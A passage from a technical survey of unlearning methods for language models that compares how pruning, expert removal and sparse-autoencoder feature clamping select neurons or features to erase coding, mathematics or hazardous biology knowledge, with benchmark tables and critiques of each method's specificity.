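The method then divides importance on the target set by importance on the reference set and deletes the neurons with the highest ratios. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the neurons at a time and remeasured the importance of the rest before each new round, because other parts of a network can take over the function of deleted neurons. When they deleted the same number from OPT-1.3B all at once, the results were similar for small deletions, but with larger ones, coding accuracy sometimes rose as they deleted more neurons.

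In OPT-6.7B, the method could lower accuracy at predicting code by about 35% with a 5% drop on general text, or by about 80% with a 20% drop. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text. The next table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. An attention neuron here is one coordinate of a head's output, before the layer's output weights are applied.

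| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective than deleting single attention neurons. On a different accuracy measure, the gaps were 15 to 19 points for heads and 35 to 38 for neurons.

Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons, but after these results they suggested that it makes neurons more specialised. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show whether dropout has this effect.

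Average absolute activation was the most reliable of the four measures overall. The choice of measure hardly mattered for feed-forward neurons in OPT, but it mattered a lot in Galactica. Frequency, which counts activations above zero, suits OPT's ReLU neurons better than Galactica's, which use a smoother activation function. Attention neurons have no activation function, and Pochinkov and Schoots did not use frequency for them.

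Pochinkov and Schoots also used the method to make models less toxic, with toxic comments as the target set and civil ones as the reference set. In Llama-2-7B, they deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. The share of toxic answers fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of deletions of the same size, MMLU accuracy was 0% and perplexity had risen from about 8 to more than 100,000. They attribute the collapse to a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers, since deleting attention neurons alone never had this effect. They suspect that these neurons have very large activations that later normalisation steps depend on.

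A ratio does little to protect neurons that are very active on ordinary text. Suppose one neuron's average activation is 300 on toxic comments and 100 on civil ones, while another's is 0.02 and 0.01. Their ratios are 3 and 2, so the method deletes the first neuron sooner. If their output vectors are equally long, deleting the first changes the layer's output on civil text 10,000 times as much as deleting the second would. A filter that excludes neurons with a large reference score, here the average activation on civil comments, would protect the first neuron whatever its ratio.

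### Comparing images with text

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted selective pruning to models that read both images and text. They wanted a model to forget facts about particular people. Earlier methods could stop it from answering when a question came with a photograph, but the model often still answered the same question in text alone. Liu, Dou and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that respond differently to the two kinds of input, and redefined frequency importance as

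|N₁ − N₂| / (N₁ + N₂ + ε)

N₁ is the number of image-and-text inputs on which the neuron is active, and N₂ is the number of text-only inputs. The method adds this to three other measures, then divides the total for the target set by the total for the reference set, as in selective pruning.

This version of frequency no longer measures general use. If a neuron is active on 90 of 100 reference inputs of each kind, its frequency importance is zero, the same as for a neuron that is never active. A low value in the denominator raises the ratio, so the frequency term can make a general-purpose neuron more likely to be deleted. Two of the other three measures also compare the kinds of input, so only the variance measure reflects how much a neuron does overall.

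Liu and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned facts about 500 invented people and were supposed to forget a tenth of them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting the top 2% of neurons lowered accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten from 49.2% to 38.4%. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.9% on the other invented people and from 51.8% to 48.0% on real celebrities. Deleting 10% of neurons instead of 2% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points on the people to be forgotten and by another 10.7 points on the other invented people. In Idefics2-8B, the corresponding further drops were 6.3 and 8.2 points. Deleting the first 2% of neurons was therefore fairly specific, but deleting the next 8% harmed what the models were supposed to keep more than what they were supposed to forget. Liu and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary study and list this instability as a limitation.

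### Scoring neurons by their contribution

*RACE* measures how much each neuron contributes to the output of its own layer, and then applies an explicit filter for general use. For one neuron at one token, let v be its activation times its output vector, and let d be the direction of the feed-forward block's total output, scaled to length one. The neuron's evidence at that token is

evidence = v · d

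The evidence of all the neurons adds up to the length of the block's output. Suppose three neurons contribute (3, 1), (1, 4) and (0, −5). Their sum is (4, 0), so the output's direction d is (1, 0), and their evidence is 3, 1 and 0, which adds up to the output's length of 4. Unlike activation frequency, this measure needs no threshold and does not depend on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activations.

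A filter based on evidence can still miss an important neuron. The third neuron has the longest vector of the three, but it has no evidence because it only cancels the sideways parts of the other two. Without it, the output would be (4, 5), which is 60% longer than the original and points about 51 degrees away from it. If a neuron did this on ordinary text, the filter would not protect it.

To combine the evidence from many tokens, *RACE* uses a cautious estimate of the average:

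score = max(0, m − t × u)

m is the average evidence, shrunk very slightly toward zero, and u is the uncertainty of that average. The multiplier t is about 1.645 for large samples, which makes the score the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. The score is meant to favor neurons that contribute steadily over those that contribute a lot on a few tokens.

With large samples, however, the penalty is small. Suppose one neuron has evidence of 1 on every token, while another has evidence of 100 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so that both average 1. The second neuron would score about 0.95 with the 98,560 token positions used in the coding experiment, but only about 0.15 with 378 positions, one for each coding problem. In practice, ranking neurons by average evidence alone gave similar but somewhat less selective results.

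The filter uses WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the reference set. In each layer, the method ranks the neurons once on the target set and once on WikiText-2. It then selects neurons from the top of the target ranking down, skipping any that rank near the top on WikiText-2, until it has filled the selection budget. Neurons further down the target ranking replace the skipped ones, so the filter doesn't reduce the number of neurons edited.

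### What the filter changed

The main test used the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 9,728 feed-forward neurons each. The target set was MBPP+, which has 378 Python problems. Without the filter, zeroing ten or more neurons per layer badly damaged everything the model wrote, so the unfiltered results are for five per layer. With the filter, the researchers could zero the top 1%, or about 97 per layer.

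| Measure | Unedited | 5 per layer, no filter | Top 1%, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (coding, target set) | 82.28 | 74.34 | 3.17 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 83.54 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.40 | 92.80 | 85.41 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 87.31 | 82.83 | 75.11 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.37 | 81.79 | 82.35 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.45 | 44.95 | 52.53 |
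| Rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 | – | 741% | 2.8% |
| Rise in perplexity on MATH-500 | – | 170% | 24% |

The perplexity figures are the clearest evidence so far that sparing general-purpose neurons protects a model. The filtered edit removed about 19 times as many neurons as the unfiltered one and still did far less damage, so the difference can't be due to a smaller edit. The WikiText-2 result somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the same collection was also used to choose which neurons to spare. MATH-500 wasn't used for that choice, and there too perplexity rose much less with the filter.

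The filtered edit lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, by 9 points on MATH-500 and 12 on AMC, probably because some of the deleted neurons serve both coding and mathematics and seldom matter in the encyclopedia articles of WikiText-2. Replacing WikiText-2 with 10,000 texts from FineWeb, a broad sample of the web, changed each benchmark score by at most about three points, so the filter doesn't depend on one particular collection of general prose. But this is little evidence of how the filter would perform with mathematics in the reference set, which is the more obvious way to protect mathematical ability.

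Coding ability declined gradually as the researchers zeroed more neurons. MBPP+ accuracy was 75.9% with 0.1% of neurons zeroed, 59.3% with 0.5% and 33.9% with 0.75%. When they selected neurons using evidence from only the first token of each answer, zeroing the top 1% still left accuracy at 70.4%. Methods that record activations at a single position per prompt may therefore miss many of the neurons that a skill needs.

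The filter also depends on the score behind it, because it uses the same score to rank neurons on WikiText-2 and on the target set. If that score ranks neurons important for ordinary text too low, the filter won't protect them. For feed-forward neurons, average activation worked nearly as well as the evidence measure at removing code: MBPP+ fell to 11.4% and MMLU-Redux stayed at 82.6%. But when attention neurons were scored with AttnLRP, which uses gradients to trace a model's output back to its units, the filtered edit lowered MMLU-Redux accuracy to 6.1%.

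The same approach removed mathematical ability from larger models. The next table shows accuracy before and after the researchers zeroed filtered feed-forward neurons, with MATH-500 as the target set.

| Model and budget per layer | MATH-500 | AMC | MMLU-Redux | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1% | 94.4 / 29.0 | 87.3 / 11.9 | 81.4 / 77.8 | 45.5 / 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 50 neurons (0.35%) | 50.4 / 8.8 | 24.6 / 2.2 | 72.9 / 69.9 | 29.8 / 24.8 |
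| OLMo-3.1-32B, 1% | 86.4 / 56.8 | 79.9 / 14.2 | 84.7 / 82.7 | 48.6 / 39.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, 5% | 86.4 / 6.7 | 79.9 / 7.5 | 84.7 / 77.8 | 48.6 / 37.8 |

General knowledge scores fell by two to seven points. In Qwen3-4B, removing mathematics also lowered MBPP+ accuracy from 82.3% to 70.2%, so it damaged coding much as removing coding had damaged mathematics. Some of the loss on GPQA may be intended, since many science questions require calculation.

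A narrower test targeted Python comprehensions, which build a list or a similar object in a single expression. Zeroing ten filtered neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B reduced the number of MBPP+ answers that used a comprehension from 55 to 16. Zeroing as many neurons chosen for Python problems in general reduced it only to 44. Of the comprehension answers that remained, 87.5% were correct, compared with 92.7% before. The 87.5% excludes answers that no longer used a comprehension, some of which were wrong because they were failed attempts at one. For example, when asked to square every number in a list, the model returned a list with a single squared expression and no loop.

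### A specificity index that misses damage

*RACE* sums up each edit with an intervention specificity index:

index = max(0, ln(T / (G + 0.01)))

T is the average relative loss of accuracy on the target tests, and G is the average relative loss on all the others, with any gain counted as zero. For the filtered coding edit, T is 0.973 and G is 0.059, so the index is the logarithm of about 14, or 2.65.

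The unfiltered edit has a higher index, 2.91, even though it raised WikiText-2 perplexity more than eightfold. The index uses only benchmark accuracy, which barely changed on the mathematics and knowledge tests. The drop in target accuracy came almost entirely from HumanEval+, where accuracy fell to zero, while MBPP+ accuracy fell by only eight points. Both benchmarks test Python, so the zero looks more like a problem with how the model handled one benchmark than a loss of coding ability.

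An edit that does very little can also score well on the index. Lowering target accuracy by 5% without affecting anything else would give an index of 1.61, close to the 1.65 for the 1% edit to OLMo-3.1-32B, which removed 58% of target accuracy on average. Judging an edit therefore also requires the size of the drop in target accuracy and the perplexity on ordinary text.

### Why filtering left little in attention

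Filtering worked much less well for attention neurons. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing five unfiltered attention neurons per layer lowered HumanEval+ accuracy from 83.5% to 45.7%. Zeroing the top 1% after filtering, about five times as many, lowered it only to 80.5%. The filtered edit also lowered accuracy by 16 points on MBPP+ and 19 on AMC, so it was no longer specific to coding. In OLMo-3.1-32B, where the target was mathematics, zeroing the filtered 1% of attention neurons lowered MATH-500 accuracy by less than a point.

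The likely reason is that the most important attention neurons overlap more across different kinds of text than the most important feed-forward neurons do. The researchers listed the top 1% of neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B for MATH-500, MBPP+ and WikiText-2. The Jaccard index of the three lists was 0.264 for attention neurons and 0.085 for feed-forward neurons. Removing the neurons that matter on WikiText-2 therefore removes many of the attention neurons that coding and mathematics rely on, and the remaining ones have weaker effects.

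Wei and colleagues, and Li and Kim, also found that safety and general ability overlap more in attention layers. The size of the units can't explain the greater overlap here, because an attention neuron is a single coordinate rather than a whole head. The gap narrows for longer lists, to 0.258 against 0.137 for the top 10%.

Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception. Zeroing 50 filtered attention neurons per layer lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 50.4% to 27.0%, while MMLU-Redux fell from 72.9% to 67.4%. Attention layers can evidently contain neurons that matter more to one skill than to others, though zeroing feed-forward neurons in the same model lowered math accuracy further and did less damage to other abilities.

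### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

If the units that hold hazardous knowledge also hold general knowledge, a developer can try to separate the two before deleting anything. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this in three mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2. The Qwen and Intern models each have 40 layers of 256 experts. The method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then removes those experts.

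Each new expert begins as a copy of an existing one. To choose which experts to copy, the researchers count how often the router selects each expert and compute

frequency on hazardous text − frequency on general text

The hazardous text concerns biological or cyber threats, and the general text comes from educational web pages. Jin and colleagues subtract how often an expert is active on general text because scoring by hazardous text alone tends to pick general-purpose experts that are active on everything. Liang and colleagues score experts the same way, but use refused requests instead of general text.

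The method keeps the original experts after copying them, but multiplies their outputs by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 to weaken the knowledge stored in them. Jin and colleagues say that setting these outputs to zero would severely damage general ability. Because the method weakens the same experts it copies, the penalty on general use also determines which existing experts are weakened.

The researchers then trained the model on both general and hazardous text. On general text, the router can't use the new experts, so the original ones must work without them. On hazardous text, only the new experts and the router can be updated. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the researchers kept the new experts' weights fixed during this training, so everything those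 experts held came from the original experts that the frequency rule had picked. The ablations test the training steps but not this rule, so it is unknown how much the subtraction helps.

After removing the new experts, Jin and colleagues use RMU, an existing unlearning method, to remove the remaining knowledge. RMU trains a few early layers so that the model's internal vectors move toward a fixed random direction on hazardous text but stay close to their old values on general text. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

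| Model version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, new experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, new experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| WMDP-Bio, RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| MMLU, original | 82.4% | 85.0% | 74.3% |
| MMLU, new experts removed, then RMU | 77.2% | 81.0% | 68.7% |
| MMLU, RMU alone | 81.8% | 84.5% | 72.2% |

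Removing the experts left most of the hazardous knowledge in place, and RMU accounted for much of the reduction. Combining the two removed more than RMU alone, by 4 to 15 points, but also lowered MMLU scores by a further 3.5 to 4.6 points. For Qwen3.5, the loss against the original model is 5.2 points. The loss of less than three points that Jin and colleagues emphasise is the difference between the cleaned model with and without its new experts.

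Much of the MMLU loss was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects fell from 88.7% to 68.2%, while accuracy on all the others fell from 84.4% to 83.2%. With RMU alone, accuracy on the biology and health subjects was 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that their method removes knowledge more deeply, since RMU suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves related knowledge intact. The drop also means that their method is less specific, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a model that still knows ordinary biology.

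The edits aimed at cyber threats did less damage to general knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell from 51–59% to 26–29%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points. However, Gemma 4's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

A control experiment in Intern-S2 shows that what the model forgot depended on which experts were removed. Before the RMU step, the researchers removed eight random original experts per layer instead of the eight new ones, and repeated this five times. WMDP-Bio accuracy averaged 78.9%, close to the 79.4% before removal, whereas removing the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU fell by about one point either way. The method therefore put some of the hazardous knowledge in the new experts, but those experts were no less important to general ability than random ones.

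### Does the knowledge come back?

A low score right after an edit may not last, because training on other material can restore what a model seemed to have lost. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test this for selective pruning, citing the resources that retraining requires. Jin and colleagues trained their edited models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The table shows the models' WMDP-Bio accuracy after this training.

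| Training procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experts put back for training, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Training without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Jin and colleagues highlight the result in the first row. During training, the router sends biology-related tokens to the new experts. Much of the relearned knowledge therefore ends up in those experts, and the developer removes it by removing them afterward. This works for a developer who wants to train a model further before releasing it.

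Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the second row is closer to their situation. In Qwen3.5, ordinary training without the experts raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 32.4% to 63.0%, which undid about 60% of the original reduction. The model still recovered less than it did after RMU alone, so removing the experts made the knowledge harder to restore. But none of this training was meant to bring the knowledge back, and a user who trained the model on biology texts would probably recover more.

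## Does a frequency cut-off work better on sparse autoencoder features?

A frequency cut-off works poorly on neurons because gated neurons are almost never silent and the count for a polysemantic neuron combines several uses. It should work better on sparse autoencoder features, since training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. One dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features, of which about 59 are active on an average token. The average feature is therefore active on 0.36% of tokens, and at most 36% of the features can be active on more than 1% of tokens. A cut-off at 1% still leaves more than 10,000 candidates.

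### Do features separate concepts better?

A rarely active feature is a clean target only if its few activations concern one thing. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. The paper compared features with coordinates of the model's hidden state, which it calls neurons, though they are different from the feed-forward neurons discussed so far. For each concept in a dataset, such as nouns or verbs, it listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. Of the Gemma-2-2B coordinates that were on at least one of the lists for four parts of speech, about 38% were on all four. The figure was 18% for features from a dictionary of about 16,000. Part of that drop occurs because 80 units are 3.5% of the model's 2,304 coordinates but only 0.5% of the dictionary, and the top 0.5% of two rankings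 usually overlap less than the top 3.5%.

A unit can also be on several lists and still tell the concepts apart, for example by averaging 2 on sports news and 6 on business news. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compared each unit's whole range of activations across k concepts:

separability = √(D / log₂ k)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of all the concepts' activations mixed together minus the average entropy of each concept's activations alone. The score is 0 if a unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if they never overlap. The table shows the average score over all units in Gemma-2-2B.

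| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state coordinates | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Sparse autoencoder features did better on every dataset, but the score favours units that are rarely active. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a feature that is active on a single word in the dataset counts as perfectly separable.

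Their erasure experiments are a better test of whether features make good targets. *Full masking* zeroes every unit that is highly active on the concept. *Partial suppression* weakens an activation more when its strength is better evidence of the concept. Fereidouni and colleagues propose a version that multiplies the activation by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the concept given that activation. For example, if an activation of 8 is three times as likely on sports news as on the only other topic, p is 0.75 and erasing sports lowers the activation to 2. If an activation of 2 is three times as likely on the other topic, p is 0.25 and the activation falls only to 1.5.

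The researchers scored each edit by the drop in accuracy on the erased concept minus the average drop on the others. Features scored higher than the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons with their partial suppression method, but in only 19 of 40 with full masking. On news topics, partially suppressing the 65,000 features scored 0.60 and raised perplexity by 0.23, while partially suppressing the coordinates scored 0.35 and raised it by 0.39. Fully masking the same features also scored 0.60 but raised perplexity by 4.8, and on parts of speech it had no selective effect. Features are therefore better targets, but they lose much of their advantage when the edit ignores how strongly they respond.

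Separability also correlated with how selectively the edits worked, at 0.77 for partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. These correlations pool features with hidden-state coordinates, so they partly reflect that features did better on both measures. They are weaker evidence that more separable features are better targets within the same dictionary.

### A 1% cut-off for hazardous biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. Their target set was text related to bioweapons, and their reference set was WikiText. They selected features in three steps:

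1. Measure each feature's activation frequency on both sets.
2. Drop every feature that is active on more than about 1% of reference tokens.
3. Rank the rest by their frequency on the target set and take the top 10, 20 or 50.

Farrell and colleagues call this frequency "sparsity", and later papers on the method use the same term. In this usage, high sparsity means that a feature is active often, the opposite of the usual meaning.

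The edit sets a selected feature to a negative value wherever it is active and leaves it at zero elsewhere. The cut-off therefore directly limits how much ordinary text the edit can change, unlike with Tripwire's clamp. With ten features, each active on at most 1% of tokens, the edit changes at most 10% of tokens.

Farrell and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero was not enough. They studied a layer-9 feature in Gemma-2B for natural selection and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.9 on the hazardous biology questions of WMDP-Bio. On one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model gave the right answer, A, a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to 0 or −5 changed almost nothing. Between −10 and −15 the model began to favour C, and by about −20 it gave C more than 99%. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the feature was set below −30. The model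 now put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer instead of spreading it across the options, and Farrell and colleagues say it is unclear which outcome a developer should prefer.

They also tested whether the selected features mattered for what they add to the residual stream or only for detecting dangerous text. Whenever a selected feature was active, they clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge than clamping the selected features and did more damage on ordinary text. In Gemma-2B, it removed just as much knowledge, so the selected features there may have served mainly to detect dangerous text, with any large disturbance being enough to remove the knowledge.

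In Gemma-2-2B, clamping features and RMU could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more. It raised the loss on web text less than RMU did, as expected, since the features were chosen to be inactive on most ordinary tokens. By that measure, clamping 10 features worked better than clamping 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the interventions would have to improve.

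### A cut-off one hundred times stricter

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, replaced WikiText with general biology text and lowered the cut-off to about 0.01%, or one token in 10,000. A feature for cells or proteins might seldom activate on Wikipedia text, but it would now exceed the cut-off and be excluded from editing.

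Two edits were tested on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. *Clamp Prime* sets five selected features to −300, but only when their activation exceeds a value slightly above zero. *Refusal Clamp* acts when the activation of any of ten selected features exceeds 0.05. It sets a different feature, which an automatic labeller had tied to refusal, to −500 and leaves the selected features unchanged. The MMLU column covers history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

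| Version of Gemma-2-2B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, which is 0.82 for Refusal Clamp and 0.81 for RMU. Refusal Clamp removed four more points of hazardous knowledge than RMU, but it also lowered general accuracy by nearly five more points. The reference sets differed too, since RMU was trained to preserve the model's behavior on WikiText, while the clamps avoided features common in general biology. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their method look better on subjects close to biology.

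The stricter cut-off did not prevent capability loss, perhaps because biology abstracts are a poor guide to which features matter for history or geography. The table also omits Farrell and colleagues' original clamp, so we can't tell from it how much the stricter cut-off helped by itself. It is unclear whether Refusal Clamp makes the model refuse. Pushing a refusal feature far below zero should, if anything, discourage refusals, and in a small adversarial test the edited model produced gibberish, as the RMU model did.

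### A ratio and a trigger

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, dropped the frequency cut-off. Their method, dynamic guardrails, measures a feature's importance by its squared activation:

importance = average of (activation)²

ratio = importance on the target set / importance on the reference set

The method keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratios, ranks them by importance on the target set, and usually selects 10 to 20. Because importance is the mean squared activation, a feature that activates rarely but strongly can look more general than one that activates often but weakly. A feature with an activation of 1 on 10% of reference tokens has an importance of 0.1, while one with an activation of 10 on 1% of them has an importance of 1. Farrell and colleagues' frequency cut-off would drop only the first.

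Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring the activations with a simplified model of the network, in which a feature shifts the output by a fixed amount per unit of activation. Zeroing the feature then changes the output, as measured by KL divergence, in proportion to its average squared activation. The constant of proportionality is larger for features with more influence on the output. It cancels out in the ratio but not in the final ranking, so a strongly active feature with little influence can outrank a less active one that matters more.

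The second change is to decide for each prompt whether to edit the model. The method measures the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If that share is higher than in 95% of reference texts, the method clamps all the selected features on every token of the prompt. Otherwise the model runs unedited. A passing mention of viruses in a history question should therefore not trigger clamping.

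The comparison below uses the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. It includes only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, so the unedited model's accuracy is 100%. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the setting that removed as much hazardous knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

| Method | WMDP-Bio answers still correct | MMLU answers still correct |
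|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The MMLU figures differ by only one or two questions out of 305. With Farrell and colleagues' method, all the errors were in human ageing. This is the subject closest to biology, and WikiText probably does little to protect it.

To test the new selection rule without the trigger, Muhamed and colleagues clamped the features it selected as Farrell and colleagues had. At equal clamp strengths, WMDP-Bio accuracy was 8% lower on average than with features chosen by frequency, and MMLU accuracy was comparable, so the new rule helped. But without the trigger, clamps strong enough to remove most of the knowledge also lowered MMLU accuracy, which stayed above 99% with the trigger. The full method beat the original by 30 points, so most of the gain seems to have come from the trigger.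 This comparison is rough, because the 8% is an average over many clamp strengths and the 30 points is the gap between the two methods' best settings.

Muhamed and colleagues also searched a public database of feature labels for "Biology" and chose 20 features without measuring any activations. With a trigger at 60% of tokens, these features still outperformed RMU and the original clamp. They had to try several thresholds to find that one, so the result is somewhat optimistic. They also found that the trigger could make up for a less selective ratio.

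The method still worked when the target and reference texts were hard to tell apart. Muhamed and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the Harry Potter books and on a fan encyclopedia about them, then tried to remove only what it had learned from the books. The model's score on questions about the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and its score on the encyclopedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU lowered the book score only to 32.6. These tests compare whole methods, so they don't show whether the ratio or the trigger made the method work despite the overlap.

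Results of this kind may also depend on the dictionary. Of the tests of autoencoders in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), unlearning was the most sensitive to how the autoencoder was built and trained. The same frequency cut-off can also be more lenient in one dictionary than in another. Farrell and colleagues' dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had about 59 active features per token, and the one in Muhamed and colleagues' main test had 142. The average feature in the second is active on 0.87% of tokens, so a 1% cut-off that would be lenient in the first is close to the average in the second.

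### Writing the change into the weights

Clamps and triggers run alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights can switch them off. In CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues instead train the model itself to stop activating certain features, which they select by the difference in token counts and the minimum activation ratio described earlier.

The LoRA training lowers the selected features' activations on the target set while keeping the model's internal vectors close to their original values on the reference set and on 20 sentences about the subject. Those sentences are included so that the model can still write about the subject fluently. In the table, "biology" is the accuracy on high school and college biology questions, and a separate model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

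| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | Biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP preserved knowledge of ordinary biology much better than RMU did, while removing a similar amount of hazardous knowledge. Its advantage was smaller for cyber threats. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber to 29.4%, compared with 33.7% for RMU, but its MMLU accuracy was two points lower than RMU's. The two methods differ in both what they suppress and their training terms, so CRISP's advantage can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

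In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) later tested both methods on 18 topics, from Harry Potter to cannabis, using the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They then trained the edited models on a few paragraphs about each topic to see how much knowledge returned. Each cell gives the accuracy of the unedited model, CRISP and RMU, in that order.

| Questions | Gemma-2-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
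|---|---|---|
| Removed topic | 73% / 33% / 43% | 84% / 37% / 23% |
| Similar topics | 89% / 71% / 72% | 92% / 77% / 78% |
| MMLU | 54% / 53% / 50% | 65% / 59% / 62% |
| Removed topic, after retraining | – / 55% / 56% | – / 76% / 70% |

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than RMU in Gemma but less in Llama, where it also damaged general knowledge more. Both methods lowered accuracy on similar topics by 14 to 18 points, whereas CRISP lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by less than three points in Ashuach and colleagues' test. Different reference sets probably explain much of this gap. Ashuach and colleagues contrasted virology with general biology, while Suslik and colleagues contrasted each topic with random Wikipedia sentences, which rarely mention similar topics such as other fantasy novels.

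Some of the knowledge may also lie outside the layers these methods edit. When Suslik and colleagues removed the topic from the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input as well, accuracy after retraining fell from 76% to 52% for CRISP in Llama.

Newer methods replace the cut-off with gradual suppression or change the dictionary. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) ranks features by their average activation on the target set minus their average activation on the reference set. It then suppresses each feature according to that difference, so a feature that barely favours the target hardly changes. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) trains an autoencoder whose target features activate weakly on background text, which moves the penalty on general use from feature selection to dictionary training.

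In image generators, the normalised score that Cywiński and Deja introduced in *SAeUron* (2025) keeps broadly active features from dominating the ranking. But it doesn't separate concepts that share features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* shows that using SAeUron to remove cartoon dogs damages images of flowers in cartoon style.

### What very frequent features do

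Using a cut-off means assuming that frequently active features are either important to ordinary text or useless as targets. CRISP's biology experiments support this assumption, because the most frequent features on both sets mainly concerned formatting and the structure of text. But such features may instead be faults of the autoencoder, and excluding them from edits would then not protect the network's general abilities.

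Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B. They call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. From the model's internal vectors at layer 25, they removed all the directions that dense features described, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of equally many ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense ones as before. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model, and Sun and colleagues identified several of their roles:

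- Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or document.
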